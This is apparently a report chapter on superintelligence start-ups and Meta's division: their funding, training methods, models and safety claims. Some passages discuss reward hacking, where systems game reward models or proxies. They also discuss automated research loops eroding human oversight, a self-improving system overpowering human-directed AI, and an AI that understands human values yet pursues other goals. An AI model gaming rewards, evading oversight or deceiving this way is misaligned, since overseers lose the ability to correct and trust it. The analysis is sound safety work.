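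Outsiders can therefore judge his diagnosis but not his remedy. His diagnosis included a prediction that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". A year later, it had not petered out. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), a forecast dated 14 November 2026, cites rapid capability gains by competitors such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These gains do not refute his point about learning from few examples. A company can compensate for a model that learns slowly by training it far more, and Sutskever may have underestimated how far that would go.

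### Ideas against computing power

Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as a period when researchers tried out many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 as one when companies mostly made the same kind of model bigger, which appealed to them because the results were predictable. He expects a return to research, "just with big computers", because the supply of text for pre-training is finite and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

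This matters to SSI because the company has much less money than its main rivals. Sutskever argues that important ideas have been proven with little hardware. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. He also says SSI's disadvantage is smaller than it looks, because other companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and many of their staff work on products.

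Patel had two good objections. The first was that OpenAI, by public estimates, was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. The second was that researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, so if SSI had 50 ideas, it would need a lot of computing power to find out which was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his rivals divide their budgets among many projects and that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others.

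He did concede that more compute helps a company build the best possible system once it has the right idea. The Nvidia deal, eight months later, is consistent with that view. Dina reports that SSI explained the deal by saying it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling". That may mean an idea has passed its small-scale tests, but SSI has not published any.

### A machine that learns on the job

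Sutskever also has his own definition of superintelligence. He points out that a person is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people have to learn jobs as they go. He wants to build something more like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. The technical term is continual learning, which means that a model keeps acquiring lasting knowledge after its training ends.

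This suggests a route to superintelligence that does not depend on Good's intelligence explosion. In the interview, Patel described copies of the model learning different jobs at the same time and then pooling what they had learned. The combined system would know every job in the economy even if no copy had ever improved its own design. Sutskever expects rapid economic growth from such systems but doubts that one company would end up with everything. He thinks competitors would specialise, since mastering a field would still take a great deal of computing power and experience. Patel replied that the first company to have such a learner could set copies to work on every field. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his intuition was against it.

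A machine of this kind has to learn out in the world, which makes a pure straight shot difficult. Asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, Sutskever said "Maybe". He said it might change because the work might take a long time and because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. Even on a straight shot, he would release the system gradually. Patel added that engineers made aeroplanes and the Linux operating system safer mainly by using them and correcting the failures.

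Sutskever told Patel that building a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman would take 5 to 20 years, or until between 2030 and 2045, counting from the interview. He also said nobody yet knows how to build it. SSI's founding statement begins "Superintelligence is within reach", which is hard to reconcile with a wait of 20 years.

### No release, and a rumour of one

By 26 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration.

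Many people had expected a model in August. According to FutureSearch, this began with Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides, who said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* in July that SSI would launch one the following month. On 26 August Globes reported Baker as saying that the launch would come by early the next week. Atreides is an investor in SSI, so Baker may have had inside knowledge, but he also had a financial interest in making the company sound close to success. SSI said nothing. August passed without a launch, and none followed a similar rumour in October.

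Unnamed experts also told Globes that SSI's model could update its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) while reading. An ordinary model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it can use a document given to it in a conversation but forgets the document afterwards. The experts said that SSI's model, unlike earlier attempts, updated its weights without losing old knowledge or safety restraints. The article also quotes a Toronto researcher who claimed to have tried a remarkable model from an anonymous company but did not name SSI.

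No one has confirmed any of this. The claim matches what Sutskever told Patel about continual learning, but anyone who had heard the interview could have guessed it.

FutureSearch has since become much more doubtful about an early release. In August it gave a 38 per cent chance that SSI would release or announce a model, product or research demonstration in 2026. It lowered this to 5 per cent by mid-November and 3 per cent by 25 November. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) puts the chance of no release by the end of 2028 at 40 per cent. It gives 30 per cent to a paper or demonstration coming first, 24 per cent to a model that outsiders can use online, 4 per cent to a business or government partnership and 2 per cent to a consumer product.

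FutureSearch also expects SSI to have a model in the same class as the leading companies' by around June 2030, possibly without ever showing it to the public. All these numbers are based on very little evidence, mainly a long silence, one press release and one interview. The interview took place in November 2025, but the main forecast dates it to July 2026. This error makes Sutskever's remarks about gradual release look like a sign that something is coming soon, although he made them a year ago and SSI has released nothing since.

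### Secrecy and the safety claim

SSI has sensible reasons for keeping quiet. Sutskever thinks the industry has more companies than ideas. A small company whose main asset is an idea would lose most of its advantage by publishing it, particularly when its rivals have more computing power. Rivals would learn even from an unexplained release that a different approach works, and they would start looking for it. Secrecy may also be safer, because if SSI has found a way to make AI much more capable, publishing it would give the method to companies that may be less careful.

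The drawback is that nobody outside SSI can check whether its safety work "always remains ahead" of its capability. It is also unclear what the company would count as safe. The most specific goal Sutskever offered Patel was an AI that cares about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier to build than an AI that cares only about people, because the AI will itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so a system with this goal could give people very little weight. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion. He would also like to limit the power of the strongest systems, but he isn't sure how.

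He argues for working on safety and capability together. He suggests that AI systems are hard to align with human values partly because they learn those values in a fragile way, which is another case of poor generalisation. If so, one discovery could make a system both more capable and safer. But a system that generalised better might understand human values perfectly and still pursue something else, just as a good swindler understands what the victim wants without sharing those wishes.

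Continual learning also complicates safety testing. If a model keeps changing after its release, tests done beforehand cover only an earlier version. SSI would have to repeat the tests or show that what the model learns later cannot undo its safeguards.

Nvidia invested in SSI after getting "rare access" to its research, according to their joint announcement. This is some evidence that SSI has something worth scaling up, since Nvidia employs people who can judge. It is weak evidence about safety, because Nvidia sells the hardware and now owns part of the company, and the announcement contains no safety findings. The access also shows that SSI can let outsiders see its work without making it public. SSI could offer the same access to a safety evaluator who owns no shares in it, but it has not announced plans to do so.

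## Reflection AI, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence: three start-ups, three technical routes

SSI keeps its method secret, which leaves outsiders little to assess, but three other start-ups have said roughly how they expect to reach superintelligence. Reflection AI, in New York, started from the idea that an AI that can write software on its own will lead to one that can do most work on a computer. Ineffable Intelligence, in London, wants a machine to learn from its own experience instead of from human writing. Recursive Superintelligence wants to automate AI research. Each route needs a way to score what the machine does, because training improves only what raises the score. Developers can score software with tests and game play by who wins, but neither method works for much of what people would want from a superintelligence.

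### Reflection AI's first plan

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in March 2024. Antonoglou had helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Laskin had led the work on Gemini 1.5's reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

The company introduced itself on 7 March 2025 with a post that described it as "building superintelligent autonomous systems". Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence as "an autonomous system that will do most cognitive work on a computer". This standard is much lower than Bostrom's because it leaves out physical work and a system could meet it by merely matching office workers, although the post adds that the system should also discover better ways of working. The company planned to build a "superintelligent autonomous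 coding system" first, then extend the method to all other work on a computer.

The post gives no date for either step. Laskin has estimated that "digital AGI", a system with both broad and deep abilities, could be just three years away, according to Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*. This was his own estimate, not a company target. Sequoia is an investor in Reflection.

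The method combines a language model with reinforcement learning. For programming, it works like this:

1. The company gives the model a task, such as a bug to fix in an existing program, and prepares tests that the repaired program has to pass.
2. The model reads the files, edits them and runs the program, often over dozens of steps. One complete attempt is called a rollout.
3. A computer runs the tests and turns the result into the score used in training.

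The third step needs no human marking, so a company can run millions of rollouts, which makes programming a good place to start. The second half of the plan is harder to defend. The launch post says similar abilities "seamlessly transfer" to other computer work, but a market analysis or a legal letter does not come with tests that prove it right.

Recent results suggest that the transfer happens but is far from complete. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, found in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, led all others on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line, with 67 per cent. On a related test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63. Results from one model can't settle the question.

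### From superintelligence to open intelligence

Reflection changed its stated aim seven months after its launch. On 9 October 2025, a date given by Dataconomy, it announced that it was building "frontier open intelligence accessible to all". Its *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* argues that a few closed laboratories could end up controlling the money, computing power and talent needed to build AI. In response, Reflection proposes to release open-weight models good enough that developers everywhere choose them. The announcement does not use the word "superintelligence".

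Reflection also changed how it described coding, which in March it had presented as the way to superintelligence. By October it was describing coding as a field in which it had tested its training methods before applying them to "general agentic reasoning".

Lightspeed, a venture firm that invested in Reflection, published a post about its investment on the day the company launched. An editor's note says the firm updated the post in August 2026 to reflect an "expanded mission". The post, now titled *Open Intelligence for Everyone* (2025), still carries its original date, but it describes a supplier of AI to companies and governments that want to run models on their own machines. Reflection earns money by installing and adapting such systems and by licensing its models. News reports from the time of the launch, such as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-DeepMind Researchers’ New Startup Aims for Superintelligence*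 (2025), show the original goal more clearly.

The shift looks more like a response to the market than a change of scientific view. Reflection still trains models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and it has never said that the March plan was wrong. But customers will pay now for an American alternative to Chinese open models, and there is no superintelligence to sell them. When the company released its first model, Laskin argued from ownership: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it’s open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Reflection counts as a superintelligence project because of what it wrote in March 2025. It would be a doubtful case if judged only by its later announcements.

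### Reflection's funding and its lease

Reflection AI's first $130 million came from a $25 million seed round and a $105 million second round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Superintelligence startup Reflection AI launches with $130M in funding* (2025). The company raised much larger sums after it changed its aim. FutureSearch counts about $4.6 billion in all.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | How firm the figures are |
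|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $130 million | $545 million to $555 million | SiliconANGLE gives the higher valuation, FutureSearch the lower |
| October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | Reflection announced the amount; the valuation comes from FutureSearch |
| Spring 2026 | About $2.5 billion | $25 billion pre-money | Laskin gave the valuation; the amount comes from FutureSearch |

The date of the last round is uncertain. FutureSearch puts it in March 2026, but Laskin told CNBC in April that the company was still raising the money, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). If the amount is right, the new investors hold about 9 per cent of a company worth $27.5 billion after the deal. Reflection had not yet released a model of its own.

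Most of this money is likely to go on computing. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX in June 2026 to use Nvidia's GB300 chips at the Colossus 2 data centre, and added a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius in July. The SpaceX lease costs roughly $150 million a month, so $6.3 billion would pay for three and a half years. But either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so Reflection is committed to only about $450 million of rent at any time, and SpaceX could take the chips back within three months. Everything Reflection has raised would cover about 31 months of the SpaceX rent if it spent nothing on Nebius or its roughly 230 employees.

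Reflection may not stay independent that long. In October 2026 Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had invested $800 million in the company and was in early talks to invest more, buy it, or hire its staff and license its technology. According to FutureSearch, no outcome had been reported by 25 November.

### Beam 1.0

Reflection's first product, a coding agent named Asimov, ran on other companies' models. FutureSearch notes that Reflection's own model was due in early 2026 and came late. Reflection previewed Beam 1.0 on 5 October and released the weights on 16 October under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially.

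Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them at a time. In nearly every layer, a small router picks 8 of 256 sub-networks, called experts, to process each token (a word or part of one). Running the model therefore takes much less computing than its size suggests. Reflection says Beam needs a quarter to a third as much computing as many models in its class.

The training recipe still shows what the founders believed in 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens used 6,144 GB300 chips for just under four weeks. The main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 of the same chips for four weeks, at least 70 per cent more chip time than pre-training, and produced more than 100 million rollouts. Reflection reports that scores on its own tests were still rising as it added computing, "with no sign of a plateau".

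Even so, Beam is well behind the best models. It scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* compares this with 54 for fifth place, but the two figures may come from different versions of the index. Beam's 30 dates from 16 October, and Artificial Analysis switched to a harder set of tests on 27 October. According to Artificial Analysis, fifth place on the old version stood at 48 in September, which puts Beam 18 points behind, or 24 if FutureSearch's figure also comes from that version. On the new version, Beam scores 18 and fifth place is between 50 and 55, a gap of more than 30 points.

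Beam also trails the open models it was meant to challenge. Reflection claims only that Beam performs about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from July that its maker replaced in August. On the new index, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 46 or 47. Meta released a larger open model the day before Beam came out. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that neither Reflection's nor Meta's published scores matched those of the top Chinese models on an earlier edition of Terminal-Bench. Reflection's case to customers is that Beam finishes a task in fewer tokens, which lowers the bill. That may well attract customers, but it isn't evidence of progress towards superintelligence. Reflection is already training a larger model.

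Outsiders can check Reflection's safety findings in a way that they cannot check SSI's. Reflection rated Beam "Limited", meaning no material added danger, for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. The rating is relative to similar open-weight models, so Beam would get the same rating even if all of them were dangerous. In the company's tests, Beam refused or deflected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Anyone with the weights can repeat such tests, but can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

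### Ineffable Intelligence and the superlearner

Ineffable's stated mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence". It plans to do this by building a "superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience", according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the company's law firm. Discovering "all knowledge" goes further than any other aim described so far. The mission has no target date.

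Ineffable Intelligence is built around David Silver, a professor at University College London who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo and its successors. Fortune (2026) reports, citing records at Companies House, the British company registry, that the Canadian entrepreneur Geordie Rose incorporated the company in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind.

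In April 2026 Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion, in Europe's largest seed round to date. The new investors hold about 21.6 per cent of the company. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia took part. All three have also invested in SSI and Reflection.

The British state also holds shares in Ineffable, through its Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank. According to BusinessCloud, the bank invested £15 million, or about 2 per cent of the round. Sovereign AI (2026) says Ineffable's systems can go "beyond the limits of human knowledge". George Mills, an investment director at the bank, told UKTN (2026) that superintelligence was "one of the most significant opportunities within AI". Ineffable has not released a model, but it has announced a large cluster of Nvidia chips on Google's cloud and has been hiring.

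### Learning from experience

Silver's team at DeepMind presented AlphaZero in 2017, and daily.dev's *DeepMind’s David Silver just raised $1.1B to build an AI* names it as the precedent for Ineffable's approach. AlphaZero began with the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and no examples of human play. Given a position, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search uses those suggestions to look further ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays a whole game against itself this way. Training then shifts the network towards the moves the search rated best and the actual result. A better network makes the next search better, and within hours AlphaZero was stronger than the best existing chess program.

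A result from the same year suggests that human examples can limit a system as well as help it. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which used none, won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, generalised this argument in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They say that a system that learns by imitating people can become competent at many things but is unlikely to go far beyond them, because discoveries nobody has made are not in the data. High-quality human data is also running out. A system that learns from experience can attempt harder things as it improves, and so produce better data for itself. They want agents that learn over months or years in one continuous stream, act in the world instead of only exchanging text, and reason in whatever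 way works, even if no person thinks like that.

They also want what they call grounded rewards. When a person marks an AI's plan for an experiment, the mark reflects what that person already believes. A good plan that looks wrong to experts gets a low mark, and the system learns not to propose it. If the score comes from the result of the experiment, the system can learn that the experts were mistaken. This is the best part of the argument, and it applies well beyond Ineffable. For example, tests that run a model's code also provide grounded rewards.

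The dispute is therefore mainly about whether to begin with human text, since the leading companies all use learning from experience to some extent. Silver calls human data a kind of fossil fuel, according to FutureSearch, but it gives a learner a starting point. Two chess players who move at random will sometimes finish a game with a winner, so AlphaZero had something to learn from at the start. A program that typed characters at random would practically never fix a bug, so it would keep scoring zero. Beam could learn from its rollouts because pre-training had already taught it to program. AlphaProof, the DeepMind mathematics system that Silver and Sutton give as a more recent example, started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

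Speed is another problem. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. If each had been a laboratory experiment lasting a day, a single laboratory would have needed about 120,000 years, and a thousand laboratories about 120 years. Accurate simulations would remove much of the delay, but biology has none comparable to the rules of chess, which simulate the game perfectly.

### Tasks with no clear score

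Open-ended tasks, such as writing a history of France, running a school or choosing a scientific question that deserves ten years of work, are harder still to score. Neither a final result nor a proof checker can show how well they were done. People disagree about what counts as success, and sometimes recognise it only afterwards.

Builders can ask people to do the scoring, but this brings back the human judgement that Ineffable wants to get past. They can train a second model to imitate the human judges, which is cheaper, but the system being trained may find bad answers that the model scores highly. Laskin told Sequoia that building reward models that increasingly clever systems cannot game is a critical challenge. Builders can also measure something related to the goal. For example, a health assistant might be rewarded for lowering the user's resting heart rate. Exercise does that, but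 so do certain drugs, and a reward based only on heart rate does not favour exercise.

Silver and Sutton propose combining many measurements into a reward and letting the user steer the combination. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, the system builds a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps walked, then adjusts the mixture when the user complains. A little human feedback would then direct a great deal of independent learning. This would probably work for fitness, because users can tell how they feel. It would work less well when users can't judge the outcome, which will often be the case with a machine that has gone beyond human knowledge. People could test a superhuman theory of physics by experiment, but they couldn't check superhuman advice on how to govern a country, or at least not within their lifetimes.

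MIRI's argument about mistaken goals applies here almost unchanged, and a badly chosen reward matters more in a powerful learner than in a weak one.

### Recursive Superintelligence and the automated research loop

Recursive Superintelligence is named after recursive self-improvement, which it intends to bring about directly. Its chief executive and co-founder is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist of the software company Salesforce. *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts its valuation at $4.65 billion. Yuandong Tian, previously a research director at Meta, is another prominent member. According to the headline of 机器之心's *Anthropic警告的递归AI，田渊栋新公司刚刚走出了「第一步」* (June 2026), Tian's new company had just taken "the first step" towards recursive AI.

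An automated research loop has four steps:

1. **Propose.** An AI system suggests a change to the way a model is built or trained, and writes the code for it.
2. **Run.** A computer trains a model with the change.
3. **Measure.** The loop compares the new model with the old one on a fixed test.
4. **Keep.** If the new model is better, the change becomes part of the recipe and the loop starts again from there. Otherwise the loop discards it.

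Human researchers already work like this, and Reflection's report on Beam describes one version precisely. Training a full-sized model for every idea would cost too much, so Reflection's staff test each change on a ladder of smaller models, from about 300 million active parameters up to 6 billion. For the existing recipe they fit a curve that predicts the model's error from the computing used in training. They then calculate a change's "compute efficiency":

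compute efficiency = computing the old recipe would need to reach the same error ÷ computing the new recipe used

If the new recipe needs 100 units of computing to reach a given level of error and the old one needs 112, the change's efficiency is 1.12. Reflection treats anything within 5 per cent of 1 as noise, so this change passes, provided it also helps on other rungs of the ladder and does no harm elsewhere.

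Automating the first step makes this noise more troublesome. Suppose one useless change in 40 passes the test by luck. A team that tests 40 useless ideas a year will adopt about one of them, while a machine that tests 10,000 will adopt about 250. Repeating the promising experiments removes most of these false successes but uses more computing power. Small models can also mislead. Reflection found little useful signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, which limits how far experiments can be scaled down and remain informative.

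The time that experiments take also limits the gain. In a ten-day cycle, for example, researchers might spend two days devising and coding a change, the training run might take seven and the analysis one. An AI that did the devising, coding and analysis instantly would cut the cycle to seven days, making it about 1.4 times as fast. Going much faster would require more chips, to run more experiments at once, or an AI with good enough judgement to need fewer experiments.

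An automated loop is recursive only if its discoveries are used to build the next version of the AI that proposes changes, and that version then finds improvements its predecessor would have missed. The second condition is a measurable form of the disputed step in Good's argument. A loop that only finds ways to train a small model faster is not recursive, because the AI proposing the changes gets no better at proposing them.

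### Where people remain in the loop

Even if an AI carried out all four steps, people would still choose the test. This is the most important decision in the design because the loop keeps whatever raises the score. Reflection's ladder measures how well a model predicts text and code it has not seen. A model can get better at this without becoming more honest or easier to control, and a loop that measured only prediction would discard a safety improvement that made prediction slightly worse.

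People would also set the budget, investigate results that seem too good, and decide when a new version may replace the old one or be released outside the company. These checks take time, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to cut back on them. They also get harder as the changes become stranger and more numerous, because a researcher can carefully read ten proposed changes a week but not 10,000.

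Socher is not very worried. In December 2026 he dismissed "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios" that he said were sometimes disguised as research, according to Lichtenberg. Capitalism is one of his three reasons for expecting self-improving AI not to end in an apocalypse. Companies do have commercial reasons to avoid products that harm their customers. But in Pueyo's thought experiment about automated firms, competition is the source of the danger. Market discipline also acts mainly on what a company sells, and a research loop can go wrong inside the company before there is anything to sell.

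### How soon each route could be shown to fail

Reflection is the easiest of the three to judge, because anyone can download Beam. It claims to be building the open model that developers choose. If its larger model, when released, also performs far worse than the Chinese ones, that claim will look weak within months. Reflection's older claim was that mastery of programming leads to general superintelligence. Researchers could test this by training a model only on programming tasks and measuring how much it improves at work that has no automatic tests. The improvement would have to be large to support the claim. A bad result would do little damage to Reflection's reputation, though, because it no longer makes the claim in public.

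Recursive's idea could be shown to fail almost as quickly, since each cycle of the loop produces a measurable result. A useful experiment would be to give the original AI researcher and its improved successor the same problems and the same amount of computing, then count the confirmed improvements each finds. If several generations in a row did no better than the first, the loop would be only an efficient laboratory tool. The experiment could take a year or less, but it would count as public evidence only if Recursive published the failures along with the successes.

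Ineffable could go on for much longer without finding out whether its approach works. If its superlearner has learned little after two years, it might need a better simulator, more chips or more experience, and no result would clearly rule these explanations out. The fairest early test would be whether it can learn a useful skill outside games and formal mathematics, without human text and without people designing a score for each task. Ineffable has not promised to demonstrate such a skill by any particular date.

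## Meta Superintelligence Labs: a division paid for by advertising

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the AI division of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, set it up on 30 June 2025. Its funding comes from the profits of Meta's advertising business, one of the world's largest, and depends on Zuckerberg's willingness to spend them. SSI and Ineffable rely instead on investors who may wait years for a return. MSL can buy far more computing power than these start-ups can, and millions of people already use its products.

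### Personal superintelligence

In the memo announcing the division, Zuckerberg told employees that superintelligence was coming into sight and that Meta would bring a personal version of it to everyone. He explained what he meant by this a month later in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, leaving people to live on handouts from its output. He said Meta would instead give each person a system that knew them well and helped them pursue their own aims.

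Meta published a longer letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August 2026. In it, Zuckerberg describes an agent (a program that acts on its user's behalf) that would work around the clock on a person's health, career, finances and hobbies. Billions of people would get a free version, and anyone who wanted more computing power would bid for it at auction. A private mode would hide the user's information even from Meta. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its makers intend, but Zuckerberg wants each agent to share its user's goals, "not our company's", within legal and safety limits.

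He expects people to have superintelligence "in the next few years" but gives no test for recognising it. Some of his examples fall far short of Bostrom's definition, such as his own agent, which plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends and orders the ingredients. Others, such as inventing a drug for a sick relative, come much closer. Because the examples vary so widely, Meta could announce personal superintelligence after releasing a very good assistant.

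### Safety through a balance of power

Zuckerberg's argument for spreading superintelligence widely is more political than technical. He argues that people want conflicting things, so no single system could be benevolent to all of them. He would rather have many systems, with different owners, keeping one another in check. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer, which could help its owner win bad cases if nobody else had one, but would make the courts fairer than they are now if everyone did.

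The example works because a court hears both sides and has a judge to decide. Other conflicts are less even. Someone who releases a dangerous virus has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to develop a vaccine and get it to everybody. Zuckerberg says this risk calls for extra humility, and he proposes controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of medicines. Those may be good policies, but the controls work by restricting people, not by giving everyone an equally clever agent. The auction is also a problem because it would give the most intelligence to whoever could pay most, and in a lawsuit that is often the side that already has the advantage.

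Zuckerberg recognises in Meta's letter that recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for the theory. He imagines a self-improving system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could outweigh everyone else while running on a small part of the world's computing power. Yet a company that refused to let its AI improve itself would fall behind. He proposes that Meta and others build so much capacity that they can devote enough of it to self-improvement "to remain competitive" while people direct the "significant majority" of the intelligence.

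His own figure makes this very demanding. Suppose the self-improving system has 1 per cent of the chips, is 100 times as efficient as the rest and keeps its discoveries to itself. It then has 100 units of intelligence against everyone else's 99. For people to keep a majority, the system would have to run on less than 1 per cent of the chips, so a promise to use 80 or 90 per cent for customers would be far too little. Meta could restore the balance by copying the improvements into customers' agents, but only if it chose to, acted quickly and the system allowed it.

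Zuckerberg also argues that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, Meta will have solved alignment with individuals' interests, because people would not adopt agents they did not trust. Popularity is weak evidence of alignment, because people use many products they later regret using and can't easily scrutinise an agent cleverer than they are. An agent's good behaviour when booking appointments is also little evidence of how a different system would behave while redesigning itself.

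### How Meta put the division together

Meta founded its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 and began releasing a family of open-weight models called Llama in 2023. Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, and began recruiting researchers himself, reportedly with offers of up to $100 million. That June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, for a 49 per cent stake (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion. Meta's shares carried no votes, so it did not gain control of the company. The investment also brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta, where he became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman joined soon afterwards, following Meta's failed bid for SSI.

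In August 2025 Meta divided MSL into four groups:

| Group | Work |
|---|---|
| TBD Lab, led by Wang | Trains the large language models |
| FAIR | Does longer-term research |
| Products and Applied Research, led by Friedman | Puts the models into consumer products |
| MSL Infra | Builds and runs the computing systems that the other groups need |

Two months later Meta cut about 600 of the division's roughly 3,000 jobs. It spared TBD Lab, which suggests that this group mattered most to Zuckerberg. In November Yann LeCun, FAIR's first director and a pioneer of neural networks, left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He had long argued that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, so he had little reason to stay in a division built around them.

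Some of the remaining researchers also disagreed with part of the plan. A month after LeCun left, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at FAIR, called self-improvement "fraught with danger" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They proposed building AI that gets better at doing research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, so that the human researchers improve too. This would keep people involved in the research that Recursive Superintelligence wants to automate. It may also be slower, which is a serious drawback if Zuckerberg is right that a company that holds back falls behind.

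In January 2026 Zuckerberg created Meta Compute, an organisation that plans the company's data centres, and made Gross responsible for long-term capacity. In August he announced that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

### Where the money comes from

Advertisers paid Meta about $196 billion in 2025, nearly all of its $201 billion revenue. The apps that carry the advertisements made an operating profit of about $102 billion. Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost $19 billion, so the company's overall operating profit was about $83 billion. The accounts have no separate line for MSL, so shareholders can't see what the division costs.

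Meta discloses its capital spending, meaning money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings and chips. This was about $72 billion in 2025, and Meta expects it to be between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Lichtenberg notes that the bottom of the range was $115 billion in January and that Meta has raised it in every quarterly report since. The middle of the current range is nearly double the 2025 figure, or about $2.7 billion a week. At that rate, Meta takes about three weeks to spend as much as SSI has raised in total. Some of the equipment runs advertising and other ordinary services, so not all of this spending is on superintelligence.

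Even Meta's advertising business can't comfortably cover such sums. Meta's operations generated about $116 billion of cash in 2025. If that stayed the same, capital spending of $140 billion would leave the company $24 billion short before any payments to shareholders. Growth in advertising should close part of the gap, and Meta can borrow the rest. In October 2025 it sold $30 billion of bonds, which it has to repay whether or not its AI succeeds.

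Meta's reliance on advertising is also in tension with the project's aim. An agent that knows a person's health, finances and plans would be very useful for choosing advertisements. The private mode would prevent Meta from using the agent that way for people who switched it on, and Meta would then need to earn its return from subscriptions or the auction.

### The Hyperion vehicle

Meta arranged for someone else to do most of the borrowing for Hyperion, a huge data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm. The joint venture is a separate company that owns the site.

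1. The buildings, power supply, cooling and network connections cost about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80 per cent of the venture and provide about $21.6 billion of this. Meta owns 20 per cent and provides about $5.4 billion. The chips are extra.
2. Meta contributed the land and the construction work already under way. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash at the start, and Meta received a payment of about $3 billion from the venture.
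3. Blue Owl's side raised most of its money by selling about $27 billion of bonds through a holding company, with the bond investor PIMCO as the main buyer. The total is larger than Blue Owl's share of the building costs, presumably in part because interest falls due before any rent comes in. The bonds run until 2049 and pay about 6.6 per cent, or $1.8 billion a year.
4. Meta rents the whole campus once it is finished. The first lease lasts only four years, but Meta can extend it. The bondholders depend on this rent for their interest and repayment.
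5. Meta also gives a "residual value guarantee" for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the campus has lost too much value, it may have to pay the venture compensation, up to a fixed limit.

The $27 billion of bonds is therefore the holding company's debt, not Meta's. Meta owes its share of the construction costs, rent for as long as its lease runs, and any payment due under the guarantee. For example, if Meta left when the guaranteed value was $24 billion and the campus was worth $14 billion, it would owe the $10 billion difference, subject to the guarantee's limit.

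This arrangement gives Meta flexibility and makes its balance sheet look less indebted, but Meta pays for both through its rent. The rent has to cover the bonds' higher yield, which is roughly a percentage point above that of Meta's own long-dated debt at the time, or about $270 million a year. Meta also keeps much of the risk. It would be most likely to abandon Hyperion if demand for AI collapsed, but the campus would then be hard to let to anyone else, so the guarantee would cost Meta the most.

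### What shareholders can do about it

Shareholders who think this spending is a waste of money can't stop it. Meta has two classes of shares, and Zuckerberg owns almost all of those that carry ten votes each. In 2025 he held about 14 per cent of the company's shares but about 61 per cent of the votes. He can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined, which is why proposals to give every share one vote keep failing. Unhappy shareholders can complain, sell their shares, or sue if they think the directors have broken the law.

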